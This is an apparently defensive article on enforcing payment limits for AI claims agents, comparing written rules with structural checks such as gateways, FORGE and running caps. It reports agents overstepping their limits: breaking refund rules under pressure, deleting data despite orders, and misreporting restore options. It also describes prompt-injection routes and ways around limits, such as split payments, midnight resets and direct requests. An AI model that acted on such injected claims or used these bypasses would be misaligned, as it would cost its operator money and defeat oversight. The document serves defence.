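Some of the text in the model's context comes from people seeking payment. Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a document attached to a claim, in the hope that the model will follow them as if they came from its operator. An invoice might include a statement that the full amount has already been approved, perhaps in text too faint for a person to notice. The model receives the invoice and the system prompt as parts of the same context. If it treats the statement as true, it writes an ordinary payment request, and the payment software cannot detect that the request resulted from a claimant's text.

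The text need not be hidden or phrased as an instruction. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support ticket in which a customer comments that a staff member has already agreed to a full refund. Stettler and colleagues tested a similar claim of approval, in which a user first asked for ordinary support and then said that a manager had verbally approved deleting some user accounts. Agents with a general-purpose prompt and access to every tool carried out a destructive action in 23 of 60 runs, compared with 3 of 60 for specialist agents with their own prompts.

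A user can sometimes get an agent to break a stated rule just by insisting, without making any false claim. In a retail test in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), the system prompt allowed refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card. A simulated customer demanded that the money go elsewhere, threatened to complain and refused a transfer to a human. Agents built on leading models of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, broke the rule. This rule restricted where refunds went, but a claimant could press for a larger amount in the same way.

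A claimant who gets a refusal can also send the claim again. If the agent wrongly pays with probability p each time, and each attempt starts afresh, the chance of at least one wrongful payment in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at 5%, the chance of at least one wrong payment passes one half at the fourteenth attempt. Tian and colleagues point out that this calculation overstates the risk when p is an average across claims whose rates differ. If p is zero for half of the claims and 10% for the other half, the average is still 5%, but 14 attempts at each claim succeed for about 39% of the claims rather than 51%. They still measured a high risk in the most affected model, which released the restricted item at least once in ten attempts in about three-quarters of cases after an approved exception.

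An agent can also exceed its authority without making a payment. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, the agent may offer a small goodwill credit, but the customer demands a far larger refund, and a reply that promises the refund is wrong. Such a promise falls under the agent's authority limit because it can commit the company. In the Air Canada case, which Stettler and colleagues cite, a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. Unless something checks the agent's messages before they go out, its limit on promises is advisory even if every payment passes through a structural check.

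### Clear rules, broken anyway

The Replit deletion of July 2025 is hard to attribute to any of these causes, because an order to change nothing leaves little room for interpretation. The agent was able to delete the database because it had access, but that doesn't explain why it chose to. Its own explanation would be weak evidence, since it had already misreported whether a restore was possible. An insurer investigating an overpayment may likewise know exactly what the agent did and what access it had, but have to guess at the reason. The insurer can still remove that access.

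People break clear limits as well. Heartland Tri-State Bank was a farm lender in Elkhart, Kansas, with $139 million in assets. Between 30 May and 7 July 2023, its chief executive had the bank wire $47.1 million, in ten transfers, to a cryptocurrency wallet in his own name. According to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Heartland Tri-State Bank* (2024), he appears to have been caught in a scam that draws victims into ever larger investments.

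The bank had a limit of $5 million a day for each sender. Three of the first seven wires exceeded it, the largest by $5.3 million. On 24 June the board cut the limit to $3 million and required an officer's approval for every wire. The chief executive then sent three more wires, all above the new limit.

The wires were plainly unusual. They went to a cryptocurrency platform, and in a sample month the year before, only one of the bank's 16 outgoing wires had been above $1 million. The chief financial officer and other employees still approved them. They followed the rule that more than one person must handle a wire, but the second person also worked for the chief executive. The chief executive had been at the bank and its predecessor for about 30 years, was one of the larger shareholders in its holding company and was prominent in the town. The inspector general concluded that his position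 made employees reluctant to question him.

By late July the bank had gone from $13.7 million of capital to a deficit of about $35.3 million. Regulators closed it on 28 July, at an estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund of $54 million.

Heartland's wire limits were more than an instruction, since before 24 June they were "built into the wire system". The Federal Reserve OIG reports that senior staff got around them but does not explain how. However they did it, the limits didn't bind the people whom the chief executive could give orders to. An examination in 2019 had required the board to document its yearly review of the limits, and the board had complied, but this documentation had no bearing on whether staff would refuse an order from the chief executive.

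Language models are trained to do what people ask, so a message that appears to come from the head of claims may influence the agent more than a line in the system prompt. Unlike Heartland's staff, who knew that their orders came from their chief executive, the agent may be unable to verify who sent the message.

### What a written limit is good for

A written limit is still useful. It takes one sentence to write, and the insurer can change it in a minute. It can also cover matters outside the scope of a payment check, such as what the agent promises a customer, and it can call for judgement, as in "Ask a supervisor about smaller amounts too if the receipts look altered."

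The main advantage of a stated rule is that it works before the agent tries to do anything. In the $1,200 refund test, agents with a general-purpose prompt had to rely on hints in the tool descriptions. They paid a refund in 54 of 60 runs and handled the request properly in only three. Agents whose prompts contained the policy for their area handled it properly in 57 of 60 runs in one arrangement and 54 of 60 in another. These agents also divided the work among several specialists, so the instructions may not account for the whole difference, but it is large enough that they probably account for much of it.

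An agent that has been given the limit can tell a customer at the outset that a supervisor has to approve the claim. Without it, the agent may promise $2,900, try to pay it, and respond badly when the payment is refused.

In another test, Stettler and colleagues used a refund procedure that required the agent to offer a subscription extension and then a service credit. The agent could refund up to $500 only after the customer had declined both. When software blocked early refunds, none went through, but six of the 20 runs with a blocked attempt never reached a valid refund. If the agent had followed the written procedure better, those six customers would not have been left without a refund.

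In the same test, agents found a procedure harder to follow than a single figure. Even when told to look up the policy, agents without the block refunded too early in 5 to 18 of 30 runs, depending on the arrangement. An insurer that relies on written rules should expect agents to follow "no more than $2,500" more reliably than "no more than $2,500, after the inspection and once the excess has been deducted".

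### How far training has helped

Developers train their models to follow instructions, and on some measures the models have become much better at it. In the airline test by Hong and colleagues, GPT-5 broke the rules much less often than GPT-4o. But when Li and colleagues compared models with their predecessors from the same developers, violations under pressure had become less common in five product families and more common in four. In the tests of approved exceptions, some of the newest models were among the worst affected.

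Training aimed at a known fault can work much better. Tian and colleagues trained 11 of the affected models on conversations in which a more reliable model released an approved exception and withheld a restricted item. Afterwards, at least 99.9% of runs were free of violations, and the models still released approved exceptions. The improvement mostly carried over to kinds of tasks not included in the training, though not for every model.

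The effect of training depended on the choice of examples. When the researchers left the approved exceptions out of the training conversations, one model, granite-4.2-8B, did worse than it had with no extra training. Its share of runs without a violation fell from 81.8% to 42.1%.

Developers can nearly eliminate a fault once they have found it and built good examples of it. An insurer that buys a model from someone else usually can't tell which faults the developer has found. A model that does well on one test may also still do badly on another. Claude Opus 4.7, the model with no violations in 80 runs under pressure, paid an unrequested $500 in four of its ten attempts at the refund task.

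The researchers calculated that even the perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9% across tasks of that kind. An insurer with 100,000 claims a year would care about a rate of one in a thousand, which could mean 100 unauthorized payments, but 80 runs are far too few to detect a rate that low.

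## Structural limits: how a payment request is checked

An insurer does not need to know how often its claims agent will request too much money if the payment software rejects every such request. Many ideas for making that rejection reliable come from military computing in the early 1970s.

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) gives an expert panel's advice on protecting the classified data. The panel was mainly concerned with a "malicious user" who had a legitimate account and could run any program on the machine. The claims agent also has a legitimate login, and it can request any payment, either by mistake or because of a misleading invoice from a claimant. The insurer should therefore plan for the worst request the agent could make. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock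 AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* similarly advises developers to treat the language model as "an untrusted actor".

Anderson's solution was a reference monitor, a component that compares every attempt to use a program, file or device with a list of what each user may do. It has to meet three requirements. It must always run, because any program that can skip it becomes part of the security system and needs as much scrutiny as the monitor. An old program that pays the insurer's invoices overnight without the check would be an example. The monitor must also be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter it can remove its restrictions. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, or nobody can be sure that it works in every case.

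Anderson judged that no commercial system of the time met all three. The hardware of one computer, the HIS 635, confined each program to its own area of memory. But programs depended on the operating system for input and output, and the hardware check was off while most of the operating system ran. Counting the whole operating system as part of the monitor would not have solved this, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and testers had already broken into it several times.

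The monitor for a payment limit includes the line of code that compares the amount with 2,500, as well as the code that receives the request, identifies the sender and passes the payment on. A mistake in any of these can let through a payment that should have been blocked, so the limit is harder to verify than the comparison alone.

### Refusing by default

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One is default denial, under which the system refuses every request unless a rule permits it. The alternative is to allow every request unless a rule prohibits it. The two approaches can give identical results if the rules are complete and correct, but they differ when someone makes a mistake.

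Suppose a programmer types `pay_claims` in a rule, but the payment tool is called `pay_claim`. If the rule permits payments of up to $2,500, no rule covers the real tool, and the system refuses every payment. Customers complain within hours and somebody fixes the error. If the rule prohibits payments above $2,500, the prohibition never applies. Small payments go through as usual, so the insurer may find the error only after an unwanted large payment. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred default denial partly for this reason.

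Default denial also covers cases that nobody thought about. If the developers later give the agent a tool for sending claimants prepaid cards, a list of prohibitions that doesn't mention cards would let the agent load one with any amount. Under default denial, the agent can't use the tool until someone writes a rule for it.

Another of the eight principles is complete mediation, which corresponds to Anderson's requirement that the monitor always run. Saltzer and Schroeder conclude from it that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Otherwise, an agent with a $2,500 limit could get around it by passing for a supervisor. They also conclude that designers should be wary of software that saves time by reusing stored decisions. If the insurer lowers the limit at noon, a decision stored that morning may still reflect the old limit.

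### Deciding and enforcing

Many systems use separate components to decide whether a payment may go ahead and to enforce that decision. A policy engine stores the rules and approves or rejects each request. The enforcement point holds the request until the decision arrives, then forwards or refuses the request. This separation lets the insurer change a limit without changing the code that releases money, and it lets several enforcement points share one set of rules. The drawback is that the enforcement point must be able to tell a genuine approval from a forged one.

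*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) solves this with digitally signed tokens. When an agent proposes a tool call, the policy engine runs its checks and issues a token if they all succeed. A gateway in front of the tools verifies the signature and confirms that the token is still valid and matches the agent, the action and the resource. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. An agent without a token can still propose a payment, but the gateway won't forward it.

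The token's listed fields do not include the amount. This omission may be harmless in AgentCap, which relies on trusted software to carry the same call through both steps. An insurer that adopted the design should still add the amount, so that the gateway would reject a token issued for $900 if it arrived with a request for $9,000.

### How AWS's gateway handles a $750 refund

AWS's gateway for agents also separates the two jobs. AWS's *Policy Overview* gives an example rule, written in AWS's rule language Cedar, that lets a refund agent issue refunds of less than $500. If the agent tries to refund $750, the request goes through four steps:

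1. The agent writes a tool call to refund $750 on a particular order. The call reaches the gateway together with a login token that contains the user name "refund-agent".
2. The gateway turns the call into an authorization request. This contains the user's identity, the name of the tool, the gateway that received the call, and the order number and amount.
3. The policy engine compares the request with its rules. The user, tool and gateway all match the refund rule, but 750 is not less than 500, so the rule does not apply.
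4. No other rule permits the refund, so the engine's answer is to deny it. If the insurer has set the engine to enforce its decisions rather than only log them, the gateway refuses the call and the refund software never receives it.

A refund of $450 would match the rule at the third step and go through.

The user name comes from the login token, which the model can't manipulate, according to AWS, but the amount comes from the model. Relying on that amount is safe as long as the refund software pays exactly what the gateway checked, because an agent that understates the amount then also pays less. It would not be safe to rely on a figure the agent only reports, such as the total already paid on a claim. Cedar also evaluates each request separately (InfoQ, 2026), so limits that depend on earlier payments need an additional tool, such as Dogwood, a newer AWS language.

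AWS's *Policy Integration Examples* contains a complete program for the refund agent, with a naming error that illustrates default denial. The rule permits a tool called `RefundTarget___process_refund`, but the program registers the refund service under the name `RefundTool`. The rule therefore appears to match no tool, so the gateway would refuse even the $450 refund that AWS expects it to allow. (AWS checks new rules against the list of available tools, which may catch the mismatch first.) The program also defines an emergency rule that forbids all refunds, but it uses the same wrong name. If a correctly named rule were permitting refunds, switching on the emergency rule would not stop them.

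### Permit rules and forbid rules

Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule matches, but denies it if any forbid rule also matches. The order of the rules makes no difference.

A forbid rule should override permit rules, so that a new permit rule can't accidentally raise an agent's limit. Suppose one rule permits the claims agent to pay up to $2,500, and a colleague later adds another that permits every login in the property department to pay up to $10,000. The agent's login belongs to that department, so its limit is now $10,000, although nobody has edited the agent's own rule. A rule that forbids the claims agent to pay more than $2,500 would keep the lower limit in place, whatever the permit rules allow.

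The insurer should therefore write both a permit rule and a forbid rule. The permit rule fails safely if someone misspells it, and the forbid rule protects the limit from permit rules that other people write. A forbid rule alone isn't enough under default denial. AWS lists this as a common pitfall and gives the example of a developer who forbids amounts above 1,000 but permits nothing, so the system refuses everything.

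A forbid rule can also block more than its author intended. In another AWS example, one rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, while a second forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers, so gold customers get no refunds. AWS provides software that can detect such conflicts before the rules take effect.

For the claims agent, the permit rule could look like this:

```
permit(
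  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ClaimsTarget___pay_claim",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"(the insurer's gateway)"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "claims-agent" &&
  context.input.amount > 0 &&
  context.input.amount <= 2500
};
```

AWS's refund rule uses `<` ("less than"), but the claims agent may pay up to and including $2,500, so its rule needs `<=` ("at most"). The matching forbid rule should use `> 2500`, because `>= 2500` would block a payment of exactly $2,500.

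The amount must be greater than zero because a payment of minus $3,000 would otherwise fall within the $2,500 limit. The effect of a negative payment depends on the payment software, so it is simpler to rule out negative payments.

The rule and the payment software also need to use the same unit. The refund tool in AWS's example accepts only whole numbers, and repair bills rarely come to a whole number of dollars. An insurer with a similar tool might count in cents and change a $2,500 limit to 250000. If the payment software still treated amounts as dollars, the rule would permit a payment of $250,000.

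Neither rule prevents a supervisor from paying more, because both apply only to the claims agent. The supervisor's login needs its own permit rule with a higher limit.

The gateway also leaves tools off the agent's list if its rules would always refuse them. The payment tool stays on the list because the agent may use it for small amounts. So unless the system prompt states the $2,500 limit, the agent discovers it only when a request fails.

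### Where to put the check

The gateway is one of four places where the insurer could enforce the limit. The places differ in what the agent would have to control to pay $10,000 without approval.

| Where the check runs | What the agent would have to control to exceed the limit |
|---|---|
| The agent's own code | The files or the running program that contain the check, or a payment tool that the check doesn't cover |
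| A gateway in front of the tools | The gateway's rules, a login with a higher limit, or a login to the payment system that works without the gateway |
| The claims or loan system | The system's authority settings, a more senior user's login, or a way to pay from outside the system |
| An account with limited funds | The top-ups, or another account |

A check in the agent's own code may be adequate if the agent can only call a few fixed tools. It is much weaker if the agent can also run commands or edit files on the same machine. AWS considers checks in code more robust than a prompt but argues that they become hard to audit when spread across many tools. It recommends its gateway instead, describing it as "a single checkpoint the LLM can't circumvent". That is true only if the agent has no other login to the payment system.

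The claims system has information that a gateway usually lacks, such as earlier payments on the same claim. A loan system can add the amount requested in a new application to what the borrower already owes, while a gateway may receive only the application. A check in the claims or loan system can also apply to staff and other programs that use that system.

However, some software checks the amount against the limit only on the screen where an adjuster enters the payment. An agent usually sends its requests directly to the system behind that screen, which bypasses the check. Before relying on a claims system's existing limits, the insurer should find out whether they apply to direct requests.

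An account with limited funds is the hardest limit to get around, but the bank has no information about the claim, so it can't tell a correct payment of $2,000 from a wrong one, or one claim from another.

In general, a check closer to the point of payment is harder to bypass but has less information available. An insurer whose claims system can already refuse over-limit payments should probably give the agent its own login to that system, with a limit of $2,500, and add a gateway as a second check. A payment then has to pass both checks, so the lower limit applies if the two limits differ.

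### FORGE: a monitor for agents

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) built FORGE, a reference monitor for agents, and tested it on several kinds of work (*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*). FORGE wraps the functions through which an agent calls tools and sends web requests. As the agent works, it records each message, tool call and result, and links each one to the earlier events that may have influenced it.

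When the agent tries to act, FORGE pauses the action and assembles the relevant facts, including the user's identity and the events that led to the request. It then checks the action against rules written in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. If a rule denies the action, FORGE blocks it and returns an explanation, and the agent can try something else.

A rule can depend on the record of earlier events as well as the request itself. For example, the insurer could permit a $4,000 payment only if the events that led to the request include a supervisor's approval of that claim.

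One of the tests had a requirement like this. A team of agents investigated whether certain drugs were associated with certain health problems, and an agent needed a supervisor's approval before it could read drug-label data from the US Food and Drug Administration. The agents read the data without approval 40 times in 15 trials without FORGE, and never in 15 trials with it. FORGE blocked 40 attempts, and the agents then went through the approval step and tried again. Their final answers were correct in every trial, with or without FORGE.

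In a smaller test, an agent had to summarize a document that contained hidden instructions to send secret merger plans to an outsider. The agent's prompt included an instruction not to leak data, but the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With FORGE, it sent them in none of the trials and still completed a harmless version of the task every time.

The customer-service tests came from τ²-Bench, in which an agent deals with simulated customers under a long written policy. Palumbo and colleagues ran three models through 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, four times each. The agents always had the policy in their prompts, so the comparison shows what enforcement added to the written rules:

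| Share of runs that succeeded | Airline, prompt only | Airline, with FORGE | Retail, prompt only | Retail, with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| Average | 74.7% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 87.4% |

Blocking an agent's actions probably helps it succeed because a forbidden action, such as cancelling a ticket that the airline doesn't allow customers to cancel, spoils the task if it goes through. An agent that gets a refusal and a reason can still correct its mistake. The results fit this explanation. FORGE blocked something in 33 of the 150 combinations of an airline task and a model. Success in those 33 rose by 31.1 percentage points, which is enough to account for the whole average gain in the airline tests.

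Gemini's small drop in the airline tests was three runs out of 200, so it could easily be chance. On a stricter measure, which counts a task only if all four attempts succeed, Gemini fell from 76% to 68%, or four tasks out of 50. This may also be chance, but an insurer shouldn't assume that enforcement improves every agent's work.

τ²-Bench measures whether the agent completed the task, not how often it broke a money limit. Many of its rules concern other matters, such as which bookings a customer may cancel. The results suggest that an agent can work productively under a strict check, but they don't show how many over-limit payments a check would prevent.

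FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the rules deny it, provided that two assumptions hold. The first is complete mediation, meaning that every action goes through FORGE's check. FORGE checks the tool calls and web requests that pass through the functions it wraps, but not, for example, a network connection that the agent's code opens at a lower level. The second is that the facts FORGE uses are accurate. For a $2,500 limit, the main fact is the amount in the request. For an airline rule against booking bags that the customer didn't want, FORGE has to infer from the conversation whether the customer asked for bags, and it could be wrong.

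The guarantee also doesn't cover mistakes in the rules. FORGE can use a language model to translate a written policy into Datalog, but the model may omit or add conditions. Palumbo and colleagues therefore require someone to validate the translation before FORGE enforces it.

### Delay and refused work

The check takes almost no time. With 32 agents working at once, FORGE's median decision took 0.19 milliseconds measured at the monitor, or 0.72 milliseconds measured at the agent. With FORGE, the average airline run took 70.7 seconds instead of 67.1 and cost 26.6 cents instead of 25.7.

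The delay is longer when FORGE refuses something, because the agent has to read the refusal and try again, but a few extra seconds hardly matter to someone waiting for an insurance payment. In the drug-safety test, where refusals were common, the average trial took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4 and cost 7.1 cents instead of 5.9.

Refused work can be a much bigger drawback. AgentDojo is a set of tests in which agents do office, travel and banking tasks using sources that contain text meant to redirect them. Palumbo and colleagues used it to compare several defences. Their agent was built on GPT-4o and already had a simple protection, which repeated the user's original request after each batch of tool results.

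| Defence added | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model chooses the permitted tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, with rules about each action and its details | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| FORGE, with no important action after reading untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

FORGE nearly eliminated successful attacks when it used the rules about each action and its details, but the agent completed about a quarter fewer of its ordinary tasks. The simpler defence in the second row let through more attacks but allowed the agent to complete more of its tasks. Which is better depends on how much harm an attack could do. Blocking the extra attacks may well be worth the lost work for an agent that can send money, but probably isn't for one that only books meeting rooms.

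Even the 0.9% overstates how many attacks got past FORGE, because the benchmark counts some attacks as successful when the agent tries a harmful action, even if FORGE blocks it. Without those attacks, the figure is 0.2%. The remaining attacks affected the agent's written reply to the user, which FORGE did not check in this test. At an insurer, the same gap would let an agent make a customer a promise that nothing had checked.

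GPT-4o and the versions of GPT-4.1 used in the drug-safety and merger-plan tests are old models. Newer models may resist more attacks without help, which would reduce the benefit of enforcement, while the refusals could still do about as much harm. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo with the newer GPT-5.4 and found that it lowered the rate of successful attacks to zero, though they ran each test only once.

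A plain $2,500 limit should cause far fewer mistaken refusals than FORGE's AgentDojo rules, because it is clear whether an amount is more than $2,500. FORGE's rules had to establish whether the user had asked for an action and whether its details came from an acceptable source, which is often unclear. Nearly all the payments the limit refuses are ones the agent should have sent to a supervisor anyway, so the insurer would pay for those reviews under an advisory limit too.

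But an amount limit would not stop a claimant from using a doctored invoice to get the agent to send $2,400 to the wrong account. AgentCap's rule against this kind of attack rejects a payment if the recipient's details appear only in untrusted text. In claims work, those details often come from the claimant's documents. An insurer that adopted the rule would have to refuse many honest claims unless it already had verified bank details for its customers and their repairers.

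## Split payments, running totals and false amounts

A kitchen fire causes $9,000 of damage, and the claims agent makes four payments of $2,250, one to each tradesman who sent an invoice for the repairs. Each payment is below the $2,500 limit, so the gateway correctly lets all four through. The insurer has paid $9,000 on a claim that no supervisor has seen.

Payment for a repair may be split without anyone intending to avoid the limit, because it is sensible to pay each invoice as it arrives. But an agent under pressure to close claims could also find that four small payments succeed where one large payment fails, and a dishonest repairer could learn the same from experience. Checking each payment separately does not distinguish between these cases.

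A cumulative cap would stop this. The payment software keeps a running total in its own records and checks whether the new payment would push it over the cap. If the cap is $2,500 per claim, the first $2,250 payment leaves $250, so the software refuses the second.

An organisation can limit both the size of each payment and the running total. *Provable Compliance* (2026), a proposed protocol for authorizing transactions, gives the example of a purchasing agent that may pay approved cloud suppliers up to $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per month. Even large firms can fail to limit totals. When a trader at the American bank Citigroup entered a mistaken order in 2022, the bank had no hard block on an order's total value.

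### Which payments belong together

A running total needs a rule for which payments to add up, and each choice leaves a different gap.

| The cap applies to | What it would stop | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| One claim | Four payments of $2,250 on the $9,000 fire | The same fire, registered as four claims |
| One payee | Twenty false invoices from one repair firm, on twenty claims | False invoices from twenty firms with the same owner |
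| One borrower | A second loan that takes the total debt over the limit | A loan to another company that the borrower owns |
| One day | A thousand wrongful payments in an afternoon | One wrongful payment of $2,400 every day for a year |

A cap per claim relies on the claim number. If the agent or a customer registers the same fire four times, one loss gets four numbers and four separate caps. The claims system can reduce this risk by comparing details that are harder to vary, such as the policy number, the address and the date of the loss, and adding up the amounts of any claims that match.

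Strict matching misses claims with a misspelled address, but loose matching joins unrelated claims, for example after a hailstorm, when every house in a street may claim for the same day. Fairly loose matching seems right outside storm season, because a missed match can cost the insurer thousands of dollars, while a false one leads only to an unnecessary review.

Payees are better identified by bank account number than by name, because "Hill Plumbing" and "Hill Plumbing Ltd" may be the same firm. Connected firms with separate accounts are harder to spot. IACRC's *Multiple contract awards just under procurement thresholds*, a guide to signs of corruption in purchasing, warns about small firms that win many contracts for unrelated goods, each just under a threshold. Such a firm may be a shell company that an official controls. For an insurer, the equivalent would be a repairer that invoices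 for both plumbing and antique restoration.

Lenders have a similar problem with borrowers. Two companies with different names may both depend on one owner's income, and their loan applications may not show this. To enforce a cap per borrower, a lender therefore needs records of owners and guarantors as well as loans.

### The largest loss before anyone notices

Matching will never catch everything, and it doesn't help when a faulty update makes the agent overpay thousands of unrelated customers. A daily cap limits the damage in that case by an amount the insurer can calculate.

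Suppose the payment software accepts up to 400 payments a day from the agent, and staff take three days to notice a fault and stop the payments. If L is the limit on one payment, n the number of payments a day and D the number of days, the largest possible loss is

L × n × D = $2,500 × 400 × 3 = $3 million.

This assumes that every payment is for the full $2,500, is entirely wrong and is impossible to recover, so the real loss would nearly always be smaller. With a daily cap of C, the agent can pay no more each day than the smaller of L × n and C. If C is $100,000, the largest loss becomes

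$100,000 × 3 = $300,000.

The value of n should be the largest number of payments the software will accept, not the usual number. An agent that normally makes 100 payments a day could make far more if it malfunctions, and if nothing limits the number, the first formula gives no maximum. The daily cap holds however many payments the agent attempts.

D runs until the payments stop. If a clerk notices the fault on Friday evening but nobody with authority to disable the agent works until Monday, D includes the weekend. Halving D reduces the maximum loss as much as halving the cap, and it doesn't delay any customer's payment.

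The cap has to leave room for ordinary work. If the agent's 100 daily payments average $700, they total $70,000, so a $100,000 cap is enough. After a storm, however, the agent might reach the cap by mid-morning, and the remaining customers would wait until someone raised it. An early warning can help staff respond before payments stop. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what staff spend on AI models, gives an example rule that sends an email at 90% of a monthly allowance and blocks further use at 100%. Rules in that system are enabled by default, because a cap that someone forgot to switch on "silently does nothing".

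A daily cap gives little protection against slow losses. One wrongful payment of $2,400 a day adds up to $876,000 in a year without approaching a $100,000 daily cap. The insurer would have to find these payments another way, such as by reviewing a sample of paid claims.

### What happens at midnight

If the daily cap resets at midnight, the agent can make 40 payments of $2,500 in the ten minutes before and another 40 in the ten minutes after. That totals $200,000 in twenty minutes, twice the cap.

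The reset also affects the three-day estimate. A fault that begins at 11.50 p.m. on Monday and lasts 72 hours falls on four calendar days, so the loss could reach $400,000 instead of $300,000. A monthly cap has the same weakness at the end of each month. If the $25,000 allowance in *Provable Compliance* reset each calendar month, the purchasing agent could spend $50,000 in one night.

A rolling cap avoids this by adding up the payments of the previous 24 hours at each request. At five past midnight, the $100,000 from just before midnight still counts, and the agent regains capacity only as each payment becomes a day old. The software has to store the time of every payment, and staff may find it harder to tell when the next payment can go out. A simpler option is to keep the midnight reset and add an hourly cap. With an hourly cap of $20,000 that resets on the hour, at most $40,000 could go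 out around midnight.

### Two payments at once

A correct running total can still fail when two requests arrive together. Suppose the insurer has paid nothing on a claim, so the full $2,500 under the cap is still available. Two copies of the agent working on the claim each request $2,000, one for the plumber and one for the electrician.

1. The software reads the amount remaining for the plumber's payment, which is $2,500.
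2. It reads the amount remaining for the electrician's payment. This is still $2,500, because neither payment has gone out.
3. It approves the plumber's payment, since $2,000 is less than $2,500.
4. It approves the electrician's payment for the same reason.

If the system checks two $2,000 requests against the running total before it records either one, the insurer pays $4,000 on a claim with a $2,500 cap. Ten such requests at the same moment could release $20,000. Programmers call this a race condition, and it can go unnoticed for months because the gap between reading the total and updating it may last only a few milliseconds.

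To prevent it, the software must check the amount and reserve it in one indivisible step. In a typical database, the instruction for the plumber's payment could look like this:

```
UPDATE claim_caps
SET remaining = remaining - 2000
WHERE claim_id = 123 AND remaining >= 2000;
```

The database subtracts the $2,000 only if at least that much remains, and it finishes one change to a claim's record before starting another. The plumber's request leaves $500. The electrician's request then fails the condition and changes nothing, so the payment software refuses it. *Provable Compliance* also reserves the money before paying. For its purchasing agent's $3,800 payment, the system reserves that much of the allowance and then uses a single-use authorization to pay.

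Checking the total after a payment is too late, even when requests arrive one by one. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 incidents in which AI agents overran their budgets, includes tests of controls that add up the cost after each call to a model. On average, these controls overshot the limit by the cost of the call that crossed it. If the claims agent has paid $99,000 today and requests another $2,400, such a check lets the payment through, records $101,400 and can refuse only later payments.

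Another option for several copies of an agent is to divide the cap among them. Four copies with $25,000 each can't exceed $100,000 together, and they don't need a shared total. But one copy may run out while another still has $20,000 left.

*Concordat* (2026) is a toolkit for coordinating agents. When one agent hands work to another, the toolkit moves part of the first agent's budget to the second. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $100 could hand over minus $50 and end up with $150. The developers fixed this in the next version.

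### When the bank doesn't answer

If the bank rejects the payment, the software can release the $2,000 it reserved. But the connection may drop after the software sends the request and before the bank replies. If the software then releases the reservation and the bank has already paid, the agent could pay out another $2,000 and exceed the cap. If the bank hasn't paid, keeping the reservation may needlessly hold up a legitimate payment.

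*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a language for writing agents' permissions and a program that enforces them. Each permission has a quota, the number of times the agent may use it. Agenra deducts each attempt from the quota before the tool runs, and does not restore it if the tool fails or nobody knows whether it succeeded.

Shivakumar and colleagues contrast this with Dyad, an app builder that gives users a limited number of free messages and returns one to the quota when a message fails. If Dyad does this by mistake, a user gets one extra free message, whereas the same mistake in a payment system can cost thousands of dollars. An insurer should therefore release a reservation only when the bank has confirmed that no money moved.

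The software also has to avoid paying twice. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that runs agents and can recover after a crash. If the system sent a request but never recorded the outcome, it marks the outcome as unknown. It may not assume that the request failed or simply send it again, but it can look up a receipt if the outside service supports this. If the insurer's software sent a payment request again, the plumber could be paid $2,000 twice.

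Agenra avoids race conditions by handling one call at a time. A lock holds each call until the program has processed the result of the previous one. This design is easy to reason about, and the mathematical proofs of Agenra's behavior depend on it, but a slow payment delays every call behind it. At 400 payments a day, the delay would hardly matter.

Its quotas count uses rather than dollars. The insurer could allow 40 payments of up to $2,500 each, which caps the total at $100,000. But if the payments averaged $700, the agent would have to stop after $28,000. The quotas also have no timed reset, so a daily cap in dollars would need a separate running total.

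Editing permissions that the agent uses up can have surprising effects. Shivakumar and colleagues give an example about deleting two objects, which is easy to adapt to claims. Suppose one permission allows a single payment to the plumber, and the next allows a single payment to the hotel where the family is staying. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either payee. If the agent pays the hotel first, Agenra uses up the first permission that fits, which is the one meant for the plumber. The remaining permission lets the agent pay the hotel again, but not the plumber.

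Agenra includes a checker for edits that would break a previously working sequence of calls. The researchers wrote 51 edits to test it, and it approved all 21 that preserved every earlier sequence and none of the 30 that didn't. An approved edit may still be unsafe. For example, raising a quota from one payment to two breaks no earlier sequence but allows a second payment.

### False figures

All these checks depend on the figures being true. The payment amount is usually reliable, but other figures only describe the payment, which can go through even if those figures are wrong.

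For example, an agent might request 2,400 euros when the limit is $2,500. If the software compares only the numbers, the payment passes, but at $1.10 per euro the insurer pays $2,640. The software should either convert the amount to dollars itself before comparing it or refuse any other currency.

A wrong claim number makes a payment count towards another customer's cap. An understated loss can get around the rule, suggested earlier, that any claim over $2,500 goes to a person, whatever the agent proposes to pay. If the agent enters a $6,000 estimate as $2,400, the claim stays with the agent. The insurer can prevent this error by taking the figure from the form the customer filled in.

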